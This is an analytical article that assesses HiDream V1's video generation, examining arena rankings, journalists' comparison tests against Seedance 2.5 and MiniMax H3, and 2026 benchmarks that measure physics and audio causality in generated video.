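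Even that ranking would record only which clip people prefer. Suppose the glass in the cat clip takes 0.6 seconds to reach the floor instead of 0.4, which implies gravity at less than half its real strength. At 30 frames per second, the fall would last 18 frames instead of 12, so counting frames would reveal the error. A voter might not notice it, or might notice and still prefer the clip for its lighting and the cat's expression.

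Using votes to support the physics claim is also circular, because HiDream.ai says it trained the model with rewards meant to match human taste. The votes are a fair test of whether that training made the clips more appealing, but not of whether it made the motion of falling objects more accurate.

Ratings also don't show how often a model fails, because a narrow win and a wide one both count as a single vote. For example, a model that produced an excellent clip six times out of ten and an unusable one the other four times would get 60% of the votes against a rival that was always decent. That would give it a lead of 70 points, more than Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash has over HiDream V1, but its users would need about 1.7 attempts for each good clip. At HiDream V1's cost on Arena, that would raise the price of a usable video from $0.97 to about $1.62. HiDream V1's failure rate isn't public.

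In July, 雷峰网 reported that HiDream.ai's 8-billion-parameter image model, HiDream-O1-Image, had become the top open model on Artificial Analysis' text-to-image board, with 1,187 points, and was the only open model in the top ten. Some users thought it deserved the position, while others harshly criticized the quality of its pictures. Both reactions are consistent with a high rating, because a model can win most comparisons and still do badly on the particular things some people want from it. The same could be true of HiDream V1, although this evidence is about a different model.

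The ratings are also weak evidence of quality in long clips. Artificial Analysis shows evaluators ten seconds at most and lets them vote after eight, but HiDream V1 can generate up to 20 seconds, and faces, objects and backgrounds have more time to drift in a longer clip.

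## What journalists found when they tested it

The rankings show that many viewers like HiDream V1's clips, but they don't describe what happens in individual clips. Two Chinese technology outlets examined individual clips in September 2026. 雷峰网 gave the same three tasks to HiDream V1, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 and timed sounds and movements in the results. 智东西 gave six tasks to HiDream V1 alone and described the clips.

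All nine tasks started from a still image and a text prompt. They tested image-to-video generation, which the two launch rankings also cover, but not text-to-video or video input. The longest clip with a reported length was 10.07 seconds, about half the maximum HiDream.ai advertises.

### How 雷峰网 set up its comparison

雷峰网 tested whether the world in a clip responds properly to what people do in it. It says a complete event has three layers: something moves, the movement leads to results in the right order, and every sight, sound and change has a cause. In its view, many generated clips have only the movement, and look dynamic because of motion blur, camera shake, fire and smoke.

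Its three tasks all depend on the order of events. A cook sets a wok alight, a drummer finishes a performance, and someone opens a cola. The cola task tested whether the fizz starts before the ring-pull opens and whether the drink moves like a liquid as it sways in the hand.

The reviewer gave each service the same reference images and Chinese prompts, turned on native sound, set a target length of ten seconds and left the default prompt processing on. The output files differed in almost every other respect.

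| | HiDream V1 | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | HiHarness | 即梦 (Jimeng) | MiniMax Design |
| Resolution | 1,920 × 1,080 | 1,280 × 720 | 2,560 × 1,440 |
| Frames per second | 30 | 24 (the file declares 60) | 24 |
| Wok and cola clips | 10.07 s | 8.00 s | 7.96 s |
| Drum clip | 7.93 s | 8.00 s | 7.96 s |

Only two of the nine clips came close to ten seconds, both from HiDream V1. The length of its clips varied with the task, while each competitor's clips stayed the same length. The variation fits HiDream.ai's claim that the system chooses a length to suit the content, but it also means the drum clip missed the requested length by two seconds.

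MiniMax's frames had four times as many pixels as Seedance's, so their sharpness is hard to compare fairly. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), an August comparison of those two models, had the same problem. The service its testers used for Seedance 2.5 offered only 720p, so they warned against attributing all of the difference in sharpness to the model. Timing is easier to compare, though the length of a frame, 33 milliseconds in HiDream V1's clips and 42 in the others, limits how precisely anyone can time what happens on screen.

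### The wok

In the first task, a cook at a night market throws a ladle of cooking wine into a hot wok. The oil crackles loudly, and an orange-and-blue flame rises. The cook then tosses noodles, red peppers and spring onions three times. The flame dies down, the food goes into an empty white bowl, and the ladle taps the rim of the wok.

雷峰网 was most enthusiastic about HiDream V1's version. It liked how the noodles loosened at the top as they rose, rolled into the bowl in a stream and left a few bits behind. The wok also made a believable clank when the cook put it back on the stove.

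Seedance 2.5's clip had attractive colours and camera work, but half the wine missed the wok and the noodles moved as a lump. The reviewer excused the spill as street-stall showmanship. In MiniMax H3's clip, every clank of the wok against the stove came at the right moment, but the noodles moved into the bowl as a solid block.

雷峰网 then timed the clips, with the help of professional software and AI models.

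| | HiDream V1 | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Ladle re-enters the wok, 2.4 s | Cook throws in the wine, 0.25 s | No time given |
| Sound | Crackle peaks, 2.5 s | Burst of sound, 0.54 s | High-pitched burst, 2.26 s |
| Flame | Grows fastest, 2.6 s | Ignites, 0.58 s | Ignites, 1.5 s |
| Largest share of the picture in flames | 36.2% | 54.7% | 30.6% |
| Time for the food to enter the bowl | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.42 s |

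In HiDream V1's clip, the ladle, crackle and flame come in a sensible order, about a tenth of a second apart. 雷峰网 presents them as action, sound and result, but the ladle's return to the wok at 2.4 seconds doesn't cause the fire, so its timing is little evidence of cause and effect. The wine should start the fire, and the article gives no time for when it goes in. The reviewer describes no change right after the wine is added, and says the flame shot up only when the cook began tossing. This can happen in a real kitchen, because tilting a wok towards the burner can ignite the vapour.

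The flame times aren't fully comparable either. For HiDream V1, 雷峰网 gives the moment when the flame grew fastest, and for the other two it gives ignition. A flame ignites before it grows fastest, so HiDream V1's may have appeared at or even before the peak of the crackle. The times are also rounded to a tenth of a second, so each gap of "about 100 milliseconds" could be anything from almost 0 to almost 200 milliseconds.

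Seedance 2.5 also got the order right, with the wine first, then the sound, then the flame one frame later. 雷峰网 complained that the whole sequence took little more than half a second.

MiniMax H3 clearly got the order wrong. 雷峰网 says the flame came about half a second before the sound, but the times it gives, 1.5 and 2.26 seconds, are 0.76 seconds apart. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but the flame is too early either way. Distance can't explain a 0.76-second delay, because sound would have to travel about 260 metres and the viewer is standing at the stall. 雷峰网 considered the flame's position a more basic fault than its timing, because it burned well away from the food supposed to be fuelling it. The flame also went out after 0.6 seconds, which the reviewer found too quick for burning wine.

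Seedance's flames lasted more than four seconds and hid most of the tossing and the food, so those spectacular seconds are the hardest to check. HiDream V1's smaller fire counts in its favour because it left more of the action visible, so any mistakes would be easier to see.

HiDream V1 showed the noodles moving into the bowl more slowly and naturally than the others did. Its clip was about a quarter longer, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the transfer took up 9% of HiDream V1's clip, compared with 6% of Seedance's and 5% of MiniMax's.

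雷峰网 doesn't report whether the cook in any of the wok clips tossed the food exactly three times or tapped the rim at the end. These are the easiest parts of the prompt to check, and they would have shown how closely each model followed it. HiDream V1 may have changed the order slightly, since the prompt put the flame before the tossing and the reviewer saw the flame rise as the tossing began.

### The drummer

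The drum task is a stricter test of sound because each visible hit should produce a particular noise. The drummer hits a red snare drum twice, then a black tom on each side, then the bass drum with a pedal, and finally two gold cymbals with crossed arms. The stage lights then turn from cold blue to red, the crowd cheers, and the drummer holds up both sticks.

HiDream V1 made an obvious mistake at the start, where a cymbal sounds before the drummer moves. HiDream.ai says that generating picture and sound together keeps them synchronized, which should prevent this kind of error. The cause is unknown. One possibility is that many training clips come from the middle of longer performances, where a cymbal struck before the cut is still ringing.

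Seedance 2.5 handled the opening best. Its soundtrack has only background noise for the first 0.45 seconds. The volume first jumps at 0.47 seconds, less than one frame before the sticks reach the drum at 0.5.

雷峰网 found that HiDream V1 did well after the opening. The drums and cymbals came in the right order, and the position, timing and tone of the hits matched. The sticks, hands, face and drum kit stayed consistent. HiDream V1's clip was the only one of the three without a hard cut or a sudden jump between frames, which the reviewer checked by measuring how much the picture changed from each frame to the next. Its largest change was less than 5 times the typical one, while Seedance's was 11.3 times.

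Seedance's jump came at the most important moment, when the drummer should have hit the cymbals. At 4.66 seconds, the sticks landed near the snare and tom instead. Within about 50 milliseconds, the drummer's arms went from their lowest position to fully raised, the lights turned red and the camera moved closer. Nobody can raise their arms that fast, so 雷峰网 concluded that the model had cut to a new shot and skipped the cymbal hit.

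The sound supports this reading. A cymbal crash spreads its energy over a wide range of frequencies, while a drum's energy is mostly at low frequencies. In Seedance's last hit, 43% of the energy was below 120 hertz and almost none was above 6,000 hertz, so it was a thud. A deep rumble followed, like one from a film trailer, and the crowd's voices came in only after 6.5 seconds.

HiDream V1's last hit came at around 4 seconds, with the arms spread wide at cymbal height, and its sound was broad enough to include a cymbal as well as a drum. 雷峰网 had asked for crossed arms, so the movement may not have matched the prompt exactly, but the model showed the hit and produced a suitable sound.

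The lights then changed gradually over about 270 milliseconds. 雷峰网 says that they followed the hit by roughly 200 milliseconds, but this doesn't match its other figures. The lights began to warm at 4.5 seconds and passed from cold to warm at 4.7, so if the hit came at about 4 seconds, the delay was at least twice as long. A lighting operator could easily be half a second late, so this isn't a fault in the clip. But this is the second arithmetic error in the article, so its timings are best treated as approximate. The errors favour different companies, since the one in the wok task makes MiniMax H3's error look smaller and this one makes HiDream V1 look more precise.

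### Three tests of planning and sound

智东西 first tested the features that HiDream.ai attributes to the planner. For the first clip, the reporter dictated a casual request and added a picture from the middle of the story. A young man, a bit tired on his way home from work, was supposed to stroke a small dog, watch it run off, and then walk on. HiDream V1 picked up the story from the picture and completed it. The man's posture also showed his tiredness. He rested an arm on his leg after stroking the dog, then leaned forward and swayed slightly as he got up.

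In its second, very short request, 智东西 asked for a cat that hears a bird and lifts its head. It thought this couldn't fill ten seconds and wanted to see whether HiDream V1 would pad it out, for instance by having a bird suddenly jump into view. The model instead made a seven-second clip in which the cat simply raised its head and stayed lazy.

The seven-second clip is decent evidence that the system can set a length other than five or ten seconds, but it doesn't show that seven was the right length. A cat can lift its head in about a second, and HiDream V1 can make clips as short as five seconds, so the system made the clip longer than it had to be. The extra time may well have helped, since a moment of stillness shows that the cat is lazy. To find out, 智东西 could have generated the same scene at several fixed lengths and asked people which they preferred.

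The third clip showed a rapper at a music festival, with lights, drums and movement in time with each other. The reporter deliberately left a character out of the lyrics in the prompt, writing 低 ("low") instead of 低音 ("bass") in the line 低音轰进胸口, roughly "the bass booms into your chest". HiDream V1's rapper still performed the complete line clearly, and 智东西 found that the mouth matched the words.

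Filling in the missing character is useful, though the planner alone may be responsible for it. The same kind of correction could annoy someone who wants an unusual line performed exactly as written. 智东西 tested only a mistake, so it is unclear whether HiDream V1 would keep unusual wording that was deliberate.

### Three tests of physical movement

智东西's other three clips dealt with movement. In one, one hand holds a screw while the other drives it into a board with a screwdriver. This is difficult for a video model because the hands, the screwdriver and the tiny screw have to stay aligned. The reporter saw the screwdriver stay on the screw, the screw sink in as it turned, and the hands complete the task.

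智东西 reports only that the movement looked natural overall, but a screw that sank twice as fast as it should might also look natural. A screw moves forward by the spacing of its thread with every full turn, so one with a 2-millimetre spacing should sink 10 millimetres in five turns. A tester could have checked this by counting the turns and measuring how much of the screw had disappeared.

The basketball clip showed a last-second three-point shot with several players in motion. The reporter praised the step back, the jump, the players' muscles, and the path and spin of the ball. At the end, the players' positions shifted slightly, which was the only fault 智东西 noted in its six tests. The shift broke spatial continuity, which HiDream.ai lists among the physical factors built into the model.

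The last clip was an Olympic 100-metre final with eight runners. 智东西 asked for the starting signal, the start, a gap opening mid-race, and two runners almost level at the finish. HiDream V1 largely produced this. The runners' arms and legs moved coherently, without obviously passing through one another, and the footsteps matched their pace.

智东西 gives no length for the race clip. An elite 100 metres takes about ten seconds, so if the clip was much shorter, HiDream V1 must have shortened the race or cut between parts of it. That would be normal in a film, but it would make the clip a weaker test of whether eight runners keep realistic speeds over the whole distance.

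智东西 concluded that the basketball and sprint clips did not break the laws of physics, and that the model showed very strong predictive ability in continuing each scene from one picture. The first conclusion fairly describes how the clips looked, but the second needs more evidence because sprints and jump shots are familiar from television. An underinflated ball or a runner tripping on a loose shoelace would have been a better test.

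### How much nine tasks can show

Neither outlet says that it generated several clips for each task, and both seem to have judged just one. Because each clip starts from different noise, one success may be luck. 智东西's six tests produced six usable clips, but a model that fails 39% of the time would still do that in about one of every twenty sets of six tests. If the reporter tried some prompts more than once and kept the best result, the six clips would be even weaker evidence of the model's reliability.

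The comparison between models has the same weakness. HiDream V1 arguably made the best wok clip and, despite the early cymbal, perhaps the best drum clip. If the three models were equally good, each would have a one-in-nine chance of coming first in both tasks, so the result is interesting but far from enough to rank them.

雷峰网's results also partly conflict with 虎嗅网's. The August test found that Seedance 2.5 followed detailed camera instructions better, while MiniMax H3 made more cinematic pictures but left out many of the shots in a fantasy script. In the drum task, it was Seedance that skipped a requested action. Both findings can be true, because a script full of camera moves and a precise sequence of drum hits are different challenges, and a model's apparent strengths can depend heavily on the prompt.

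The reviewers also knew which model had made each clip. This probably matters most for judgments such as whether noodles look appetising, and less for timings. But timings also depend on what the reviewer chooses to time. In the wok task, 雷峰网 started Seedance's sequence with the wine and HiDream V1's with the ladle. A second person who didn't know which model had made each clip might have noticed the mismatch.

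The choice of tasks probably helped HiDream V1 as well. 雷峰网 looked at planning, the order of cause and effect, and the match between picture and sound. 智东西 tested vague requests, flexible length, lip sync and movement. HiDream.ai advertises all of these features, and tests built around them are less likely to find weaknesses elsewhere. Both models that 虎嗅网 tested failed to make footage of a robot from several camera positions at once, which gives a better idea of their limits.

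Ten attempts at each of the nine tasks would have cost only about $87 at HiDream V1's median cost on Arena in December. The reviewers could then have reported how often the cymbal sounded early or the players drifted, which buyers would want to know.

### Access and ties to the company

Both reviews appeared within hours of HiDream.ai's international press release, issued at 14:15 on 17 September. A copy of 智东西's test, 网易's *实测智象HiDream-O1-Video视频模型* (2026), went up at 19:31 that day. AI科技评论 posted 雷峰网's article on 网易's news site at 20:35 the same evening, though 雷峰网's own site dates it 30 September.

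HiDream V1 was still in internal testing that day, so the company almost certainly arranged the access. Such arrangements are common in technology journalism and don't mean the company paid for the coverage. 智东西 discloses no payment or other tie, but its article mixes the tests with long passages of the company's wording and reads more like a launch feature than an independent review. 雷峰网 was more detached. It said it wanted to find out whether the claim that the model understands the real world was more than a slogan, and it reported the early cymbal plainly.

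The dates also mean that both outlets tested the model as it was in mid-September. If Arena's second HiDream entry was a newer version, the faults and strengths that the reviewers found may no longer be typical.

### Demonstration clips

Other coverage from September describes clips without saying who made them or how many attempts they took. DoNews mentions no faults. Besides the racing car with the falling engine note, it praises a clip of a night barbecue, where fat drips onto hot charcoal and sizzles, and one of a soldier in a muddy trench who phones for help, ducks and shouts a warning as shells land.

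新智元's *刚刚 中国AI占领全球前四* (2026) also praises a racing car whose engine note falls as it passes, so the two outlets may have been working from the same company material. It compares HiDream V1 with competitors identified only as "A" and "B". Model A turned the back of the moving car into the front. In a scene of an old castle door opening slowly, model A distorted the objects, and model B opened the door in the opposite direction to the push. HiDream V1 avoided these errors, but nobody can repeat the comparison without the other models' names or versions.

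Some of 新智元's examples would make good physics tests if someone measured them. In one, a tennis ball, a glass marble and a lump of modelling clay fall onto a table from the same height. The ball bounces clearly, the marble bounces much less, and the clay flattens and stays put. How high the marble should bounce depends on the table. A glass marble can bounce higher than a tennis ball on thick stone, but it bounces much less on soft wood. Most viewers expect a small bounce, so a model that always produced one would look right to them even on surfaces where it was wrong.

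Another clip shows an astronaut blowing on a floating ball of water, which wobbles, becomes round again and drifts away. The astronaut then pushes it back with a finger and drinks it. The wobble is realistic, since surface tension pulls floating water into a sphere. The contact with the finger is harder to get right, because water tends to cling to skin. 新智元 says that every movement of the water matched the astronaut's actions, but doesn't mention whether any water stuck to the finger.

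新智元 also claims that creators can now use the first clip they generate and no longer have to try repeatedly. It gives no success rate, and readers can't estimate one from a handful of selected clips.

### Tests since September

*想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了* (2026), a mid-November comparison by the outlet 光锥智能, tested which model most reliably produces a usable clip, taking into account failed attempts, speed and faithfulness to the source material. The testers spent about 100 yuan on just a few videos, which shows why retries matter to ordinary users. One prompt described a fight in an office, with folders flying and a precise block at a given moment.

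光锥智能 tested Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, but not HiDream V1, so its comparison doesn't show how much HiDream V1's failures cost. The outlet may have had limited access to the model, not known much about it or wanted to keep the test small.

The published reviews of HiDream V1 come from a few outlets with early access. The wider public may be more critical, since 雷峰网 reported mixed reactions to the company's openly released image model.

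## Controlled tests of physics in generated video

Four studies from 2026 tested physics in video from more than 20 models, including HiDream V1's competitors Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, but not HiDream V1. Each study gave several models the same large set of scenes and scored the results against a recording or a physical rule. The reviewers who tested HiDream V1 on scenes of a wok and a drum kit judged single clips, largely by eye.

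### A falling ball

Suppose a video model receives a photograph of a ball 1.6 metres above the floor, with an instruction to drop it. In a plausible clip, the ball falls, speeds up and lands. In a correct one, it also speeds up at the right rate. Without air resistance, the distance fallen after time $t$ is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t^2,$$

where $g$ is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The fall takes about 0.57 seconds, and the ball covers only a quarter of the distance in the first half of that time. The table compares this with an invented clip in which the distance grows with $t^{1.5}$ instead.

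| Share of the fall time | Correct distance | Distance in the invented clip |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| 50% | 0.40 m | 0.57 m |
| 75% | 0.90 m | 1.04 m |
| 100% | 1.60 m | 1.60 m |

Both balls visibly speed up and land at the right moment, and they are never more than about 17 centimetres apart, so finding the error requires frame-by-frame tracking.

A generated clip has no reliable scale for time or distance, so a fall that takes too long could mean weak gravity or slow motion. Researchers therefore look for relationships that hold at any speed and scale. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) compares two balls in the same clip. A ball dropped from 4 metres should take twice as long to land as one dropped from 1 metre,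 whatever the frame rate. These tests are lenient, since a clip in which everything fell at half of normal gravity would pass both.

### Comparison with filmed experiments

Researchers can also film a real experiment and check whether a model continues it in the same way. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 experiments, such as a tennis ball rolling into a rubber duck. The original team carried out each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A model receives the frame at the three-second mark and a description, and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares the clip with the recording on where, when and how much things move, and on how closely the pixels match.

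The score compares how well a generated clip matches the recording of a real experiment with how well a second real take matches it. If the movement in the two real takes overlaps by 80%, and the movement in a generated clip overlaps with the recording by 40%, the clip gets 0.5 on that measure. The final score is the average of four such ratios multiplied by 100, so a clip that matched the recording as well as the second take does would score 100. Grok Imagine Video came first of six models with 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo 1.5 with 33.4 and Wan 2.2 with 32.2. Sora 2 scored 26.5.

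These scores depend a good deal on test details. Rädsch and colleagues revised a 2025 benchmark that had found severely limited physical understanding in models such as the first Sora and Runway. They found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59 of the recordings. Revising the prompts, recordings and scoring moved Wan 2.2 from first place to third.

With the same prompts and scoring, Sora 2 got 40.6 in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026. The model behind a commercial service can evidently change while its name stays the same, so any physics score for HiDream V1 would also need a date.

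Comparing a clip with a recording also treats the recorded outcome as the only correct one. A ball's fall is easy to predict, but its path after the bounce may depend on spin or a bump in the floor that the photograph doesn't show. A clip can therefore follow physical laws and still score lower because the ball bounces in a different direction from the one in the recording.

### Judging clips and measuring them

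A judge can instead check whether a clip breaks physical laws, without a recording to compare it with. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) breaks 13 physical laws down into questions about what is visible in a clip, and applies them to 250 prompts. People or an AI model that understands video can answer such questions.

AI judges are inexpensive but often wrong about physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues asked four of them whether clips obeyed a given physical law. The best was right about two-thirds of the time, and the other three were right 50% to 55% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. People also disagree with each other. In the study by Gao and colleagues, two sets of human ratings put only 56.6% of pairs of clips in the same order, counting ties.

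Measurement avoids some of this. Thozhiyoor and colleagues prepared 529 scenes from real recordings of paired objects, such as two balls, two pendulums or two blocks on matching ramps. They removed the experimenter and the equipment from the first frame and gave it to six video generators. For each pair, they calculate a quantity $F$ that should be the same for both objects, and score the clip by

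$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}.$$

For falling balls, $F$ can be the height divided by the square of the fall time. A ball dropped from 4 metres should take twice as long to fall as one dropped from 1 metre. If it takes only 1.5 times as long, the two values of $F$ differ by a factor of 1.78, and the clip scores 0.72. In a single clip with a score of 0.54, gravity would act 2.7 times as strongly on one ball as on the other.

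| Model | Falling balls | Sliding blocks | Momentum | All eight phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.295 | 0.852 | 0.054 | 0.409 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.524 | 0.387 | 0.000 | 0.379 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.220 | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.365 | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.148 |

The momentum scores seem too low to be explained by physics errors alone. In that test, balls roll into blocks, and the model only has to get right which block slides farther, so random guessing would succeed about half the time. Scores near zero suggest that most clips don't show the event at all, because the blocks don't move measurably. Excluding the momentum and projectile tests, which both score only the order, Wan2.2-14B would average about 0.52.

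### Results for HiDream V1's competitors

Gao and colleagues published the most relevant results on 7 October 2026. Their 40 tasks include optics, fluids, melting, magnetism and surface tension. Each of eight models generated four clips per task from the same starting image, 1,280 clips in all. An AI judge first scores each clip for consistency, meaning whether the right objects and events are visible. Software then tracks the objects and measures the physics. Consistency counts for 15% of the final score and physics for 85%, but physics counts only if the consistency score is at least 80 out of 100.

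| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Best of the other six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels out in connected vessels | 97.01 | 98.16 | 99.01 |
| Light reflects off a mirror | 96.15 | 49.82 | 95.75 |
| A ball falls | 29.50 | 25.84 | 34.54 |
| Two equal masses collide | 25.37 | 26.06 | 17.05 |
| Floating ice melts | 95.61 | 0.00 | 15.00 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | 15.00 | 0.00 | 8.81 |
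| All 40 tasks | 57.76 | 54.89 | 42.46 |

The falling-ball results were very poor. Every clip passed the consistency check, so 12 to 15 points of each score came from showing a recognizable fall. That leaves Seedance 2.5 with a physics score of only about 17 to 21 out of 100.

The scoring is strict, however. For example, a pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. If it takes 1.8 times as long, an error of 0.2 in the ratio, the score on the main pendulum measure falls to about 51 out of 100. Many of the clips behind the overall score of 57.76 may therefore have been only moderately wrong, and the score doesn't mean that 42% of them were absurd.

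Gao and colleagues checked the software on 480 animations that followed the laws exactly, and these averaged 97.53 for physics. Wrong formulas are therefore unlikely to explain the video models' low scores. But simple 2D animations are easier to track than realistic footage, so tracking errors may still have lowered those scores somewhat.

### Sound and physical cause

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, tested whether seven models that generate picture and sound together produce sound that is physically plausible as well as synchronized. In one prompt, someone turns up the volume knob on a speaker, so the music should get louder. In another, a ringing alarm clock goes into a foam-lined box, so the ringing should become quieter and muffled.

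The researchers wrote 268 prompts that follow physics and 53 that deliberately break it, such as a cat that opens its mouth and barks. Each model made one eight-second clip per prompt. Three people answered yes-or-no questions about every clip, and the majority answer counted. A clip passed on physics only if it got a yes on every question about the physics of the picture, the sound and the connection between them.

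| Model | Nothing changes | An action changes the sound | The surroundings change | All 268 prompts | 53 impossible events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 73% | 55% | 72% | 66% | 21% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 43% | 27% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 11% |
| LTX-2.3 | 15% | 3% | 11% | 10% | – |

The other three models passed fewer than 2% of the 268 prompts. One of them, MagiHuman, passed only one prompt, even though it handles picture and sound in a single stream, as HiDream V1 probably does. Joint generation is evidently not enough to make sound follow its physical cause. Data, size and training may matter more than whether a model uses one network or two.

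Cause and effect was the hardest part for two of the three commercial models and close to the hardest for the third, Kling. All three did much better with a steady sound than with one that had to change because of something visible. HiDream V1 would need to make sound respond to visible events in its wok and drum clips, where reviewers and viewers mostly noticed timing.

Cui and colleagues also repeated 195 prompts with Seedance 2.0 to test whether spelling out the physical result helped, and found little difference. If HiDream V1 resembles Seedance 2.0 in this respect, a planner that writes such results into its plans would do little to make the sound more physically accurate.

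Paired prompts that differ in only one physical factor would give a finer test. *PhyAVBench* (2025) has 337 groups of such prompts, along with 11,605 new recordings of real events. The same design could test the Doppler effect in HiDream V1's racing-car clips.

### Do video models learn physics?

Some researchers expect models to gain usable knowledge of the world as they get better at predicting video. Predicting the next frame of a falling glass is easier if the model represents the glass's speed, its material and what lies below it. A model trained enough on such predictions should learn regularities that also apply to other tasks, such as controlling a robot.

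*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models and found that physics scores correlated strongly with video quality (0.84) but hardly at all with how well a model followed movement commands (−0.15). Robots can already use models that predict video. Praxis-1 is a world action model, which predicts what the camera will see together with the robot's movements. On a leaderboard hosted by NVIDIA, it completed 555 of 1,200 attempts at robot tasks, or 46.2%.

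Both points are open to objection. AI models judge the physics in WBench, and they may simply give attractive clips higher marks. In the robot test, BiMind v0.5 scored 49.2%, slightly better than Praxis-1. BiMind is a type of model that turns images and instructions into movements without having to predict video. Video prediction may help a robot, but the leaderboard doesn't show that it helps more than BiMind's approach.

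Sceptics argue that video models match familiar patterns and fail outside them. The cleanest way to test this is to train a model on simulated scenes, so that researchers know exactly what the training data contains, and then change the conditions. For example, a model trained on balls falling under Earth's gravity might have to predict a fall on the Moon, where a drop from 1.6 metres takes about 1.4 seconds. Kang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 2024 with simple simulated motion and collisions. Their models predicted new scenes well within the range of the training data but failed outside it, where they tended to imitate the closest training example.

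Those models were small and trained on narrow data. A commercial generator is trained on vastly more, so far fewer situations are unfamiliar to it, but the results for melting ice suggest that the problem persists. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If the ice has a stone inside, the level falls, because the stone displaces its full weight in water while the ice holds it up, but only its own volume once it sinks. Seedance 2.5 did very well with plain ice. With the stone, it got full marks for consistency and zero for physics, because the scene looked right but the water behaved incorrectly. A model that had learned only that melting ice doesn't change the water level would produce this pattern.

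The stone puzzle is one task with four clips, and many people who get it wrong still have usable knowledge of water. Physical consistency also seems to improve with model size. In the table from Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger model has the higher overall score in both families (0.419 against 0.205 for Wan and 0.199 against 0.148 for Cosmos), although they write that larger networks are not more physically consistent. Their results also don't contradict the correlation in WBench. All six of their generators scored about 0.8 for visual quality, so the study shows that high visual quality doesn't guarantee accurate physics, but the scores vary too little to show whether the two improve together.

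Training on more simulated video is an obvious remedy, but the results so far are uneven. Gao and colleagues tested Wan 2.2 and VBVR-Wan2.2, which is apparently the same model with extra training on a huge set of synthetic clips. VBVR-Wan2.2 scored only slightly higher overall, 37.79 against 35.66. It scored 95.75 on light reflection, where Wan 2.2 scored 0, but it scored 0 on a bouncing ball, where Wan 2.2 scored 85.66.

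HiDream.ai's claim is about physical laws, and the sceptics have the stronger evidence on that question. A robot can benefit from a model that is roughly right about cups and tables, but a physical law must also hold in cases like the ice with the stone.

### No physics score for HiDream V1

HiDream V1 may be missing from these studies because the researchers lacked access to it. The sound and filmed-experiment benchmarks came out before the model, and Gao and colleagues published only three weeks after its launch, when it was in closed testing. HiDream.ai could fill the gap cheaply. Four clips for each of the 40 tasks, 160 in total, would cost about $155 at the model's median cost on Arena.

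For now, competitors' scores are the best evidence of how well HiDream V1 follows physical laws. Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, which both rank above it on Arena, average less than 60 in the measured tests, so HiDream V1 is unlikely to follow physical laws reliably. It could still beat both models if its reward training for physical plausibility worked well.

### HiDream-O1-World on WBench

HiDream.ai has third-party benchmark results for two related models. In August it reported that HiDream-O1-World had ranked first on WBench's Navi board with an average score of 80.9, scoring 73.3 for physics and 88.0 for consistency.

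A model in WBench starts from a picture and a description, then must carry out several commands in a row, such as moving forward and turning left. The Navi board uses 158 of these cases and averages five scores, for video quality, faithfulness to the described setting, response to commands, consistency and physics. The physics score is the average of two ratings. An AI judge gives the first by checking for effects without causes and for errors in things like collisions and fluids. A second AI model rates visible faults, such as objects that pass through each other.

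Meituan LongCat, one of WBench's developers, published a copy of the leaderboard in May 2026. It predates HiDream-O1-World, so it can't be used to check the company's figures. Kling 3.0 had the highest average, 79.2, and Wan 2.7 had the highest physics score, 71.8. The company's figures would put HiDream-O1-World 1.7 points ahead on the average and 1.5 points ahead on physics. Its consistency score of 88.0 would be slightly behind LingBot-World's 88.9.

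The figures are also consistent with one another. The 20 models on the May board average 58.8 for visual plausibility and 70.7 for causal fidelity. Raising those averages by the 13.6% and 12.7% that HiDream.ai claims over the "industry average" gives 66.8 and 79.7. Their mean is 73.2, almost exactly the reported physics score. If the company calculated its score this way, Wan 2.7 is still ahead on causal fidelity, with 83.3, and HiDream-O1-World leads on the physics score because its videos have fewer visible faults.

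*DreamWorld*, the paper behind the model, is subtitled "Geometry-Grounded Video Diffusion for 3D-Consistent World Modeling", which emphasizes stable geometry. *HiDream.ai Advances Its Native Omni-Modal Roadmap* describes a memory that stores the scene's shape and the positions of objects. When the camera turns away from a table and back, the model can retrieve the table instead of generating a new one. Small add-on parts of the network also keep learning while the model runs, which helps new frames fit the scene so far.

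The company says it trained HiDream-O1-World on simulated collisions, fluids, soft objects and projectiles, but it has not said whether HiDream V1 had the same training. Their shared architecture doesn't answer this, because two models with the same design can learn quite different things from different data. The models also have different tasks. HiDream-O1-World has to keep a place stable while a user moves through it, whereas HiDream V1 has to complete an event in a single clip.

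HiDream.ai could also have entered HiDream V1 in WBench. The benchmark includes ordinary video generators, such as Kling 3.0 and Seedance 1.5, and uses the last frame of each clip they generate as the start of the next.

### HiDream-O1-Embodied on RoboColiseum

The other result is less closely related to video generation. According to *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied*, the company's robot model ranked first on RoboColiseum's Robustness leaderboard in September, with a score of 0.692. The release is the only source for this score.

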